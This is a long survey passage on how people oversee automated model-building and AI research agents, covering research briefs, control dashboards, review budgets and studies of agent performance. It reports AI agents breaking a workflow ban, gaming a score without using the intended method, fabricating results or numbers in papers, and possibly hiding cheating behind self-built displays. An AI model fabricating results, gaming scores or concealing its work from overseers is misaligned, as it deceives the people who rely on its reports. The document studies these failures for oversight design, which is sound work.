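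CoAutoML helps novices complete the form, mainly by filling it in for them. They still have to approve what it wrote, and someone who couldn't name a suitable metric is poorly placed to object to an unsuitable one, so users can approve a wrong goal without realizing it. The participants also worked on assigned problems with a known aim. People with their own data and only a rough idea of what they want from it would probably find it harder to notice that the system had misunderstood them.

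### Writing a research brief

A research brief gives an agent its question, constraints, budget and way of working. In autoresearch, the brief is a single file of plain English. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a much longer project that used a more elaborate brief and recorded every human intervention.

Safdar and Saadeldin asked one general-purpose language model to design an image-recognition model that could compare only its channels, each of which records where in the picture a certain feature appears. Similar models normally compare different parts of the picture. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because the language model could not rely on well-known recipes. The project took about ten weeks, roughly 100 experiments and 2,400 hours of GPU time.

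Three human-written documents directed the agent. The research brief contained the scientific question, the design constraints, the limits on model size and computation, the measure of success and a list of possible directions. A workflow template set out the steps of each experiment and the format of the log, and banned certain actions, such as running two experiments at once. A literature rule, which the researchers added after the first phase, required the agent to cite an earlier result for every idea or say that the idea was its own extrapolation.

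The agent chose every experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results. The researchers' full list of interventions was as follows:

| Time | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Issued the brief and the workflow template |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job, instead of repeatedly checking the queue |
| Between phases 1 and 1b | Gave access to research literature, added the literature rule and permitted changes to the code |
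| Between phases 1b and 2 | Allowed a larger model, set a harder dataset and told the agent to retune its training settings |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out that progress had stalled and asked for structural ideas over settings |
| During phase 2 | Required the agent to read the full log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document, written by the agent |
| Between phases 2 and 3 | Required bold structural ideas and a check of each idea's novelty, and offered five example directions |
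| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet-1K, a much larger image dataset |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project after 18 experiments in that phase |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose from 69.7% to 95.1% in phase 1 and to 96.6% in phase 1b. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 81.3% to 83.4%. On ImageNet-1K it rose only from 77.7% to 77.9%, and only two of the 18 experiments helped. Safdar and Saadeldin describe the final design as usable but below the state of the art.

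The first experiment, which added a standard type of layer, produced 21.4 of the 26.9 points gained on CIFAR-10. Later in phase 1, the agent ran 29 experiments in a row, and only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points. It kept adjusting settings and never determined on its own that no useful adjustments were left.

The changes before phase 1b had a much clearer effect on what the agent tried than on how often it succeeded. The share of experiments that changed the model's code rose from 5% to 76%, while the success rate went from 36% to 38%. Accuracy also began to climb again. The researchers had introduced the literature, the literature rule and the permission to edit code together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Permission alone might account for a good part of the increase in code changes.

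The wording of a suggestion also seems to have affected whether the agent followed it. The agent passed over several directions that the brief listed as possibilities, including two alternative ways of comparing channels. Before phase 3, the researchers put both on a short list of examples and required every idea to be structurally new. The agent then tried versions of everything on the list. It may have had fewer easy options left, but anyone who wants a direction explored would still be wise to make it compulsory in the brief.

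Some of the agent's failings came from the workflow template. Like autoresearch, the agent kept only changes that improved the score, and it always built on the current best design. Under this rule, the agent never keeps two changes that help only in combination, because it discards each one when it tries it alone. It also can't return to an older design and develop it differently. Safdar and Saadeldin think the rule explains most of the agent's preference for small, safe steps, but they attribute its caution after a bold change fails to the agent itself. They suggest trying a completely new mechanism every few experiments and letting the agent develop two or three designs side by side. These ideas are reasonable, but the study could not test them because it covered only one agent, one problem and one run.

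Parts of the project suggest that maintaining a brief matters more than writing a good one at the outset. Safdar and Saadeldin rewrote the instructions whenever the agent went off course, and found this more reliable than changing the model. They also spent one to two hours a day watching for faults during active phases. Written instructions were not always enough, so after the agent broke a ban on training models on the cluster's shared login machine, the team installed a script that blocked such attempts.

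### How much to prescribe

The keep-or-discard rule raises the question of how closely a brief should control an agent's work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) offers some evidence. Its agents worked on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. They aimed to raise a single number, the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

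In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues let each agent propose ideas, analyse data or train models in any order, because in preliminary experiments workflows prescribed by humans had often restricted the agents unnecessarily and worsened their results. This fits the experience with the channel model, but it is an early observation, not the study's main comparison.

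The main comparison was between a team of nine agents that were each assigned a different research direction to start from and a team whose agents chose for themselves. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and ended with a higher score. The undirected agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions, which plausibly explains the difference. Some of the difference could also be luck, since there was only one team in each condition.

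A brief can tell agents where to start without telling them how to work. Rules about the order of work can prevent a good decision, but rules about records may be worth keeping because they preserve information for later decisions. Safdar and Saadeldin required a log entry in a fixed format for every experiment, and when they briefly dropped the format to save computation, the agent's decisions got worse.

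If a brief consists mostly of a score to raise, the agent may raise it in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. On a set of maths problems, Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. They could score well without using the weak teacher, which gave the researchers no insight into how to learn from one. The researchers had tried hard to remove such shortcuts beforehand.

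*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, casts some doubt on the value of assigned directions. Agents based on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small language models. The briefing defined the behaviour to fix, listed the benchmarks and the model's current scores, and set hard rules, such as a ban on training with benchmark data. A separate AI monitor checked the code against those rules before any training began. The researchers left one further benchmark out of the briefing to test whether the methods worked more generally.

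Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They started each of 30 runs from one human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents with a human idea had to implement it faithfully first but could abandon it after a fair try if something else clearly worked better. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

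The two results may be compatible. In the follow-up, all agents began with the same survey of the literature, and the variety of their ideas declined only slightly during a run, so assigned directions had less convergence to prevent. Each attempt also took only about half an hour of training, and the agents could drop a poor starting idea. In those conditions a human's first suggestion has little lasting influence, much like the user's prior in πBO by trial 100. When only a few long training runs are possible, there is far less room to recover from a bad start, so the choice of direction probably still matters a good deal.

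## Control panels and dashboards

Once a run has started, its user can correct it only if they can see what is happening and have some way to change it. A control panel for automated model-building therefore needs displays, which inform the user, and controls, which act on the run. A chart of the scores so far is a display. A button that pauses the run or removes a kind of model from the search space is a control. For the bank's fraud detector, a reasonable panel might pair them like this:

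| What the data scientist can see | What the data scientist can change |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of model the search has tried, and how often | The search space |
| Time and money spent, and whether scores are still rising | The budget, including a pause or an early stop |
| How the leading models differ in accuracy, speed and errors | The choice of model, and limits such as a maximum response time |
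| Crashed runs and suspicious records | Which jobs to restart and which data to leave out |

A control panel's displays and controls are much less useful without each other. Without controls, a data scientist may see the search wasting its budget on slow models but be unable to stop it. Without a display of what the system has tried, they have to guess how to narrow the search space.

### Watching a search and changing it

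*ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) was an early panel with both displays and controls. Wang and colleagues first interviewed three machine-learning experts and three people who built models for biology, urban planning or finance. The interviewees cared most about deciding what to search, how long to keep searching, and which model to choose at the end. Wang and colleagues also observed that users of ordinary AutoML tools tend to distrust the result and raise the search budget as far as they can, because they have no better way to improve the result.

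ATMSeer's overview shows the best score, the number of models tried, the share of available algorithms covered, and a chart of the distribution of scores. Below that, the user can view the search at three levels of detail. The top level compares algorithms, the middle compares variants of one algorithm, and the bottom plots each numerical setting against the score. Users change the search space on the same charts, for example by unticking an algorithm or dragging the limits of a setting. They can pause a run, change it and continue from where it stopped, whereas the tools that Xin and colleagues' interviewees complained about had to start again each time.

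In one session, an expert used the charts and controls together to look for a model for an artificial dataset with 1,000 examples and ten columns. After the search had tried 150 models, the best F1 score was 0.887. (F1 combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) The charts showed that the search had tried an algorithm called extra-trees only three times, although its score was close to the best. The expert restricted the search to extra-trees, and after another 30 models the best score was 0.906.

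The expert then looked at the setting for how many columns the algorithm considers at each step. A common rule of thumb is about 30%, but the plot showed better scores between 70% and 100%. The expert limited the search to that range and reached a score of 0.922 within a total of 210 models. Wang and colleagues ran the same search 20 times without human help, with 250 models per run. Six runs scored above 0.91, but none reached 0.92.

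So the display corrected the expert's belief about a setting, which πBO does not do when it adjusts for a wrong prior. But the comparison is limited evidence that people improve searches, because it covers one session on one dataset by an expert who had worked with the researchers for months. ATMSeer also helped the experts see why the search had neglected extra-trees. The search method assigned trials to each variant of an algorithm separately, so algorithms with few variants got fewer trials. Part of the human advantage may therefore have come from compensating for a flaw that a developer could fix.

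Wang and colleagues also tested ATMSeer with 13 graduate students who had experience in machine learning or data science but not with AutoML. The students correctly answered 99 of 104 factual questions about a finished search. In a second task, eleven were confident in the model they chose. The other two were not, and wanted to check theirs with tools they already knew. Ten students first picked two or three algorithms and only later adjusted the range of a setting. All 13 used the algorithm charts, but only seven opened the most detailed level. Four of the five wrong or missing answers involved that level.

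This is good evidence that people with some training can read the panel. It doesn't show that the students chose better models than they would have with a plain list, because the study had no comparison group. Wang and colleagues thought a comparison with a simpler tool would be unfair because its users would lack the information to make informed decisions, but the comparison would have measured whether that information leads to better decisions.

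### Comparing whole pipelines

ATMSeer covers only the last step of model-building, choosing and tuning the model. Many AutoML systems also choose how to prepare the data, and they produce a pipeline, a series of steps that ends in a trained model. A poor earlier step can make a good model perform badly, so a user may need to compare whole pipelines.

*AutoAIViz* (Weidele, Weisz and colleagues, 2019) draws each pipeline as a coloured line running from left to right across a row of vertical scales. The first scales show the pipeline's preparation steps and model, and the later ones show its results, including accuracy, prediction time and how differently it treats two groups of people. Clicking on a step opens further scales for its settings. The chart sits above an ordinary ranked list, and new lines appear in it while the search is running.

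Ten professional data scientists on three continents used AutoAIViz for 10 to 15 minutes with little explanation. They answered 149 of 170 questions correctly and relied on the line chart about three times as often as on the list. Questions about settings were harder, and four of the ten miscounted the settings of one model. Some participants found the chart crowded, though it contained only 24 pipelines. Two wanted more power to tune the system by hand.

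Each participant had to pick the best pipeline. Most weighed accuracy against the other results, and about half gave up a little accuracy for a pipeline that predicted twice as fast and treated the groups more equally. One participant, a professional, chose a pipeline with no measured difference between the groups but a ROC AUC of 0.500. This score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a model that scores 0.5 does no better than chance. The display contained everything needed to reject that pipeline. A control that excluded pipelines below a minimum accuracy would have prevented the choice.

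*PipelineProfiler* (Ono, Castelo and colleagues, 2020) lets users compare pipelines from different AutoML systems. Its main users were developers in a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, who had been reading pipelines one at a time as text files. The tool arranges pipelines in a grid, with a row for each pipeline and a column for each possible component, such as a method for filling in missing values. Filled cells mark the components a pipeline uses, and its score appears at the end of the row.

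PipelineProfiler also estimates how much each component matters. It assigns a 1 to every pipeline that uses the component and a 0 to every other pipeline, then calculates the correlation between these numbers and the pipelines' scores. Some components help only in combination, so the tool repeats the calculation for pairs and triples. It reports a group only if the group's correlation is stronger than that of any smaller group within it. On a diabetes dataset, for example, pipelines that combined a certain rescaling step with a certain transformation scored higher than pipelines that used either alone.

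These correlations are useful hints but weak proof. One collection in the study had 115 pipelines and 69 components, which allows up to 54,740 pairs and triples of components. With so many combinations and so few pipelines, some will correlate with high scores by chance. A component may also look good only because the better AutoML systems happen to use it.

One developer used PipelineProfiler to improve an AutoML system that ranked 18th on a dataset, with an accuracy of 0.79. The tool's grid showed that the best pipelines first selected a subset of the columns, a step the developer's system had neglected. It also showed that the system spent about ten seconds per pipeline converting categories to numbers, although the dataset contained only numbers. After the developer fixed both problems, the system ranked first with an accuracy of 0.88, and each pipeline took under a second. The developer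 had studied rival systems' results on the same dataset, so the gain in accuracy might be smaller on other datasets, but skipping the conversion should save time on any dataset without categories.

Six data scientists then tried the tool for half an hour each and rated its usability at 82.9 out of 100 on average. Four of them developed AutoML systems and two evaluated such systems. All six had earlier told Ono and colleagues what the tool should do, so their ratings show that it met their needs but are weak evidence that it would suit other users.

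Users cannot control a search from PipelineProfiler. The developer had to rewrite the AutoML system to act on what the grid showed, which suits people who build such systems but not a bank's data scientist. Ono and colleagues hoped that later versions would let users focus the search on promising groups of components.

### Trust in the models and trust in the display

Designers often justify displays by saying they increase trust. *Trust in AutoML* (Drozdal, Dass and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three studies. In the first, four graduate students in computer science tried four commercial AutoML tools for 30 minutes each. Each student preferred a different tool, and all four had trouble understanding what the tools were doing. The main experiment examined two of the gaps the students complained about.

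In that experiment, twenty students with experience in machine learning each reviewed two packets of screenshots about four models for approving loans. The basic packet contained the raw data, accuracy scores and several charts of the models' performance. The fuller packet added either charts showing how the values in each column were distributed, with written explanations, or a diagram showing how the system had created new columns from the old ones. Half of the students saw each addition, and the order of the packets was random.

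Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 with the basic packet and 4.1 with a fuller one. Self-rated understanding rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Of the 20 students, 17 would not have deployed any of the models with the basic packet, but 16 would have deployed one with a fuller packet.

The packets described the same models, so the students became far more willing to deploy models that had not improved. That could still be reasonable, because seeing that the data look sensible is relevant evidence, and the students may have been too cautious at first. But the experiment included no bad models, so it can't show whether the added confidence was justified. To find out, researchers would also have to show people a run with a hidden fault, such as a column that gives away the answer. A good display would make people more willing to deploy the sound models and less willing to deploy the faulty ones.

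The third study gives some reason to suspect that the added information merely reassured the students. The same 20 students sorted 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust. Measures of model performance came first, followed by charts of performance and an explanation of how the system had prepared the raw data. How the system engineered new columns came 25th, yet the diagram of that process raised trust about as much as the charts of the data, which the students ranked sixth. The students may have underestimated how useful the diagram would be, or any extra detail may have made the system seem more open. Each student also saw both versions and might have guessed which one the researchers expected them to prefer.

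The students ranked the ability to edit a pipeline 17th and information about settings last. Two said that settings would matter more in research than in building a loan model, so users of a research agent would probably rank the items differently. Drozdal and colleagues add that their results concern students' first impressions, and that professionals who have used a tool for months may need other information.

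AutoAIViz had a more modest effect on the ten professionals in its study. Their understanding rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5, but the increase in trust, from 2.7 to 3.3, was not statistically significant. Weidele and colleagues suspected that a larger group would have shown a clear rise, and regretted that trust hadn't increased more. Their regret may not have been warranted, since a person who understands a system better may find good reasons to doubt it.

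Controls may even reduce trust in a model. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland cite an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who gave feedback to a machine-learning model became less confident in it, even when their feedback had made it more accurate. Together with the loan experiment, this suggests that trust is a poor measure of a control panel. Designers who aimed for trust would add explanatory charts and leave out the controls, even though the controls can improve the model. Better measures would be the quality of the models people choose and the share of faults they catch.

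### What reached the workplace

Few of these ideas had reached ordinary users by 2021. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviewees did not report using dashboards for AutoML, even if they used them for other work, and some organisations were removing charts from automated workflows because making them slowed the work down. The researchers concluded that visualisation can be a poor way to balance speed and human oversight. They suspected the available tools fitted badly with other software and were too basic for experts but too complicated for everyone else.

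*Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis, audited eight widely used AutoML tools on hiring data, four with graphical interfaces and four code libraries. Only a few gave visible alerts or explanations when a model might be unfair, and very few had dashboards that compared results across demographic groups. Most did not let users override fairness decisions or meaningfully adjust the relevant settings. AutoAIViz had put a measure of group differences on its main screen six years earlier. The thesis covers only one sensitive use, but laws in New York City and the European Union already require bias checks in hiring, so these omissions are hard to excuse.

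### Dashboards for research agents

An AutoML search produces hundreds of similar trials that fit on the same chart, whereas research agents produce code, plans, logs and written conclusions, and two of their experiments may have little in common. Kitano and colleagues (2026) encountered the resulting problems in a six-week deployment with about 200 proposals. They used a timeline of events and monitored the infrastructure separately from the agents' behaviour.

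This separation makes sense because the two can fail independently. If a graphics processor breaks down, someone has to restart the job. If an agent spends three days on tiny variations of one idea, every machine may still be running normally, so a panel that reports only on the machines won't show the problem.

The deployment also had trouble with queue-jumping, in which some jobs start before others that were already waiting. A timeline can show this by recording when each job arrived and started. Preventing it requires a control, such as a scheduler whose order the agents can't change.

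Kitano and colleagues also lacked a way to steer many agents at once. This was easier in ATMSeer, where all trials came from a single search space and one click affected every later trial. Research agents may each follow their own plan, written in ordinary language, so the user has no single object to edit. A message sent to all of them may help an agent that is still planning but disrupt one halfway through a long experiment. A more useful control might let the user select every agent working on a given idea, then pause them, cut their budget or add a constraint.

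Kitano and colleagues studied themselves using a system they knew far better than a newcomer would, and nobody compared their work with and without the dashboard. Their account is therefore more useful for learning what goes wrong than for showing that the design works.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, published by Pal and Mueller in August 2026, analyses the first 103 papers written by the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), along with scores and comments from an automated reviewing service. FARS, a group of agents, ran for more than 417 hours from 12 February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours.

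AIMC offers seven views of this collection. One shows the distribution of review scores. Three show which weaknesses occur together in reviews, which are more common in low-scoring papers, and how they change over time. The other three follow research themes, compare fields, and plot each paper's novelty against its score. A researcher might start with the overall scores, look for recurring weaknesses, and use the novelty chart to decide which papers to read.

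About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, a range that Pal and Mueller label acceptable. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missed related work or lacked statistical checks. The same automated reviews supplied both the scores and the complaints, so this pattern, though plausible, may reflect what the reviewing service penalises as much as what makes a paper bad.

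The novelty measure has a similar problem. Each keyword's value is 1 divided by the number of times it appears in the collection, so a keyword that appears 20 times counts as 0.05. A paper's novelty is the average of its keywords' values. A paper that gives a familiar idea an unusual name would therefore look original. The chart also splits the papers at the median, so about half of them always fall on the "high novelty" side, even if the whole collection is repetitive.

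Pal and Mueller tested AIMC only through their own case study. No domain experts used it, and nobody checked whether the papers it recommends are the ones most worth reading. They acknowledge that errors in AI-written papers and in AI-written reviews may compound, and say that the tool should help experts decide where to look without replacing their judgement.

Mission Control's biggest weakness is that it relies on finished papers and their reviews. Suppose an agent trains 20 versions of a model and reports only the best one. The paper may look sound, while the experiment log would show 19 failures. By the time a paper exists, the agent has also used up the computing budget, so the reader can no longer stop a bad experiment. Pal and Mueller want future versions to include logs and records of the agents' actions. Mission Control currently has no controls over the agents, and a team would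 also need live monitoring like Kitano and colleagues'.

### An attention budget

Whatever a dashboard displays, somebody has to find time to look at it. The time needed is easy to estimate:

hours of checking per day = experiments per day × hours per check

A team that runs 200 experiments in 42 days has about 4.8 to check each day. At an assumed 30 minutes each, checking them takes about 2.4 hours a day, or 3.3 hours if the team works only on weekdays. An estimate of this size is plausible, since Safdar and Saadeldin needed one to two hours a day for a project with half as many experiments.

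With ten times as many experiments, the team would have about 48 a day to check. At 30 minutes each, this would take nearly 24 hours, or three people working full eight-hour shifts on nothing else. To stay within the original 2.4 hours, one person would have to check each experiment in three minutes.

A person might be able to review each result in three minutes if it came on a short page with a standard layout. The page could show the question, the exact change to the code, the new score beside the old one, the results of repeated runs, and any departure from the research brief, so the reader wouldn't have to search the logs. Much of the benefit depends on how the page is filled in. A fixed program can copy scores and code changes directly from the records, but if the agent writes everything itself, the reader is checking the agent's description of the experiment.

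Quick checks may be a better use of limited time than careful ones, even though they miss more faults. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 experiments contain a serious fault, and that a 30-minute check finds 90% of faults while a three-minute check finds half. In 2.4 hours a day, one person could either check a random tenth of the experiments carefully and find about nine faults, or check all of them quickly and find about 50. These rates are invented, but quick checks would find more faults overall whenever they catch more than 9% of them.

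The calculation changes for faults that the short format hides. If the page has no line for the number of failed attempts, a reader can't learn from it that the agent reported only the best of 20, so some careful checks are worth keeping. Examining one experiment in 20, picked at random, would add about 1.2 hours a day and give the team an estimate of what its quick checks are missing. The calculation also assumes that the reader is as alert for the 48th page as for the first, which is unlikely because people become less vigilant when they monitor a reliable system.

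With enough runs, people can't review every result, however short the reports are. Even at three minutes each, 100 overnight runs of autoresearch would take five hours to review. The team then has to let software filter the results and show a person only some of them, so the rules for when a system should pause for human input matter at least as much as the screen layout.

### Displays that agents build

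One objection to designing any of these panels is that research agents can write code, so users could ask for whatever display they need, such as a chart of spending by research direction one day and a comparison of two failed experiments the next. A display made for one question could be simpler than a general dashboard, and nobody would have to predict what users will want to see. The Anthropic employees who build their own tracking tools could presumably hand much of that work to agents.

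The main difficulty is that the agent would choose the evidence about its own work. It might leave out something important because it doesn't recognise the problem. For example, if it dropped an awkward part of the data for what seemed a good reason, it would have no reason to chart the missing records. An agent that has found a way to raise its score by cheating might also have a reason to hide it. In either case the user sees a clean, convincing display. If extra detail can raise trust as much as it did among the students who reviewed loan models, a polished chart could lead users to trust flawed work more.

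Constantly changing a display is also a problem. People who use the same display every day learn what normal looks like, so they notice when a line that usually rises is flat. They lose this advantage if the layout, scales and definitions change each time. Two charts of "success rate" could even measure different things, if one counts crashed runs as failures and the other leaves them out.

These are good reasons not to rely on generated displays alone, but they don't rule out using them. PipelineProfiler already combined a fixed display with freer analysis. Users could select pipelines on the grid, export them to a programming notebook and examine them further in code. A similar division could work for research agents. Ordinary software would produce the core panel from logs that the agents can't edit, and the panel would always show spending, failed runs, changes to the data and departures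 from the brief. The agents could build anything else on request, with each number linked to the record it came from. If a generated chart showed 40 experiments and the core panel showed 57, the user would know to ask about the other 17.

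## Which research decisions gain from human judgement

A team that can't check every result has to decide where its attention helps most. That depends on how often a person would choose better than the agent, which varies a lot between decisions. Several experiments from 2026 give some idea of where people still help, although few compared runs with and without human input.

### Checkable targets and open directions

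Some research has a target that a program can check. Autoresearch tries to lower one number, and after every five-minute run anyone can see whether it succeeded and by how much. Other research has a general direction but no measurable target. If a data scientist wants to know why a bank's fraud detector behaves strangely at weekends, no score shows whether the investigation is getting closer to an answer, and a good line of inquiry may look unpromising for a while. The work also branches, so someone has to compare unfinished lines of inquiry and decide which to drop. A mistake on one branch can invalidate all the work that depends on it.

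Many projects alternate between the two. The data scientist might explore several explanations, settle on one, and then set an agent to reduce the weekend errors. A checkable target can still be hard to reach. As Hall and Myers (2026) point out in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, AI is now solving extremely hard open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line.

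Special tools for guiding agents in open-ended work seem easier to justify where a user and a capable agent could reasonably want different things. Some people doubt that such tools are needed, since users could simply let agents work if the agents acquire good judgement and report honestly. But good researchers approach the same problem differently, and even the best may drift from what the person who commissioned the work wanted, although drifting can be the point of research if it leads to something more important. The doubts seem justified for tools that only make up for the faults of current models, since better models will make them obsolete.

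### Agents working alone on an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper, which the original authors grade like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

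The study took its research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other aimed to build a detector that warns when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble what it was designed for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had five days, $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, and full access to a computer and the web. It could start other agents to help and had instructions to send its drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers gave no hints about either question, but they fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft.

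The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 overall and the detector paper 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented machines. Before seeing the results, nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The literature reviews also impressed the graders, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

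The trouble began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes:

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Misjudging the standard for publishable research | Tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented weak negative results as findings |
| Responding uncreatively to criticism | Added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments |
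| Failing to back out of dead ends | Rejected all six approaches to the detector within 14 hours, then never tried a new one in the days that remained |
| Using resources badly | Left more than half of their model credits unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | Planned 42 hours of exploration for the personas paper but settled on a method after five; exceeded the page limit in both papers |

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For example, both complained that the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI reviewer listed serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They also gave too much weight to an unusually lenient outside reviewing tool. It is hard to judge the AI reviewers from two bad papers, because a reviewer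 that rejected everything would have done just as well.

These failures suggest that a person could help most by judging whether an idea has had a fair test, whether the data can answer the question, and when to start again. Coming up with initial ideas seems to need less help, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that agents did about as well with their own starting directions as with human ones. However, nobody made these decisions for the agents in the shadow evaluations, so the study shows where the agents were weak but not how much advice would have improved their papers.

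Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. Like Claude, it ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake from Claude, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find data with a real-world shift, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial shifts. The rerun makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or the software around it.

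The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Such bias could lead graders to reject a borderline paper, but these papers were not borderline, and the agents' own reviewer had also rejected them. It may matter more that the agents had to submit a paper. If they had been allowed to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, they might not have presented their failed attempts as a finding.

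In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), core team members Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that their known views on self-improving AI could have influenced the work. They plan to repeat the evaluations regularly, with a team that includes people who disagree with them.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a related test from October, which used a benchmark built with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, on subjects from plasma physics to machine learning. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' records.

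Kirgis and colleagues found no such deception in their agents' final papers. The lead agents had instructions to double-check their helpers' work and caught five false or distorted reports. Catching invented results takes diligence more than judgement, and software can do much of it by comparing every number in a paper with the logs.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human-invented method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. The task had a clear score, so a checkable target does not guarantee success when the improvement depends on a new idea. Wen and colleagues' agents did far better on their checkable problem, but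 they were compared with humans who spent a week tuning existing methods, which is easier to beat than a successful invention.

### Seven amounts of human input

Unlike these tests, *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) varied how much people contributed. Liu and colleagues built a system of agents that takes a research idea through 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the finished paper's citations. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes, from full autonomy to human approval at every stage.

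In CoPilot mode, the system leads and receives human input on six matters: which earlier papers to use, which hypotheses to test, how to design the experiment, what the results mean, what the draft says, and whether the paper is good enough. It can also pause at other points when it is uncertain. Pre-Experiment mode keeps only the first three inputs, and Post-Experiment mode keeps only the last three.

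A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The last column below converts the reported acceptance rates into numbers of papers:

| Mode | Human input | Usable papers from 10 topics | Average quality | Acceptance rate among usable papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
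| CoPilot | Six selected decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Results, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

CoPilot did best. On matched topics, its papers scored 3.21 points higher than Full-Auto's and 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step's. The acceptance rates overstate its lead because they exclude topics on which a mode produced no usable paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven acceptable papers, while Gate-Only and Step-by-Step produced five each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

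According to Liu and colleagues, early human input makes an experiment feasible. On one topic, it cut a plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late input keeps the paper's claims within what the results support, but it can't supply evidence that the experiment didn't produce. This plausibly explains why CoPilot, which includes both, did better than either alone.

The results for the two halves are noisy, though. Post-Experiment and Full-Auto are the same until the system analyses its results, yet Post-Experiment produced six usable papers and Full-Auto produced eight. Most unusable runs in the study failed at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper if it has no usable results. Human input after the experiments is unlikely to explain why more Post-Experiment runs failed, so the gap is probably luck. Other gaps of that size in the table could also be luck.

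Liu and colleagues also conclude that approving every stage is worse than intervening at a few important ones, because routine approvals add noise. Their experiment is weak support for this. The human input came from scripts written in advance, not live participants, and a script can't get tired, approve something without reading it, or run out of time. Each mode also received the same input at any given stage, so Step-by-Step should have included the advice that helped CoPilot. Real people may well become careless after 20 approvals, but the experiment could not show this, or that real researchers would give advice as good as the scripts' at the six decisions. Liu and colleagues also give two different counts of CoPilot's interventions, six in one place and 19 in another, so it is unclear how much input the mode needs.

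The quality scores also have problems. For the one topic that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the scores came from the system's own final check, one of the stages where CoPilot received human input. Such scores can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues switched off the software that compares a paper's numbers with the experiment records in a separate test, accepted papers rose from three out of ten to five, but three of those five contained numbers that were not in the records.

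A larger comparison looked only at the experiments and their interpretation, on 25 topics, with two AI reviewers grading the work. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, a much smaller difference than in the study of whole papers. More than three quarters of this difference came from the analysis of results, which made up half of the total score and where CoPilot scored 0.523 and Full-Auto 0.442. CoPilot's scores for writing the code and running it were only 0.03 and 0.016 higher. If these grades are about right, human input helped mainly with interpreting the results and did little for the engineering.

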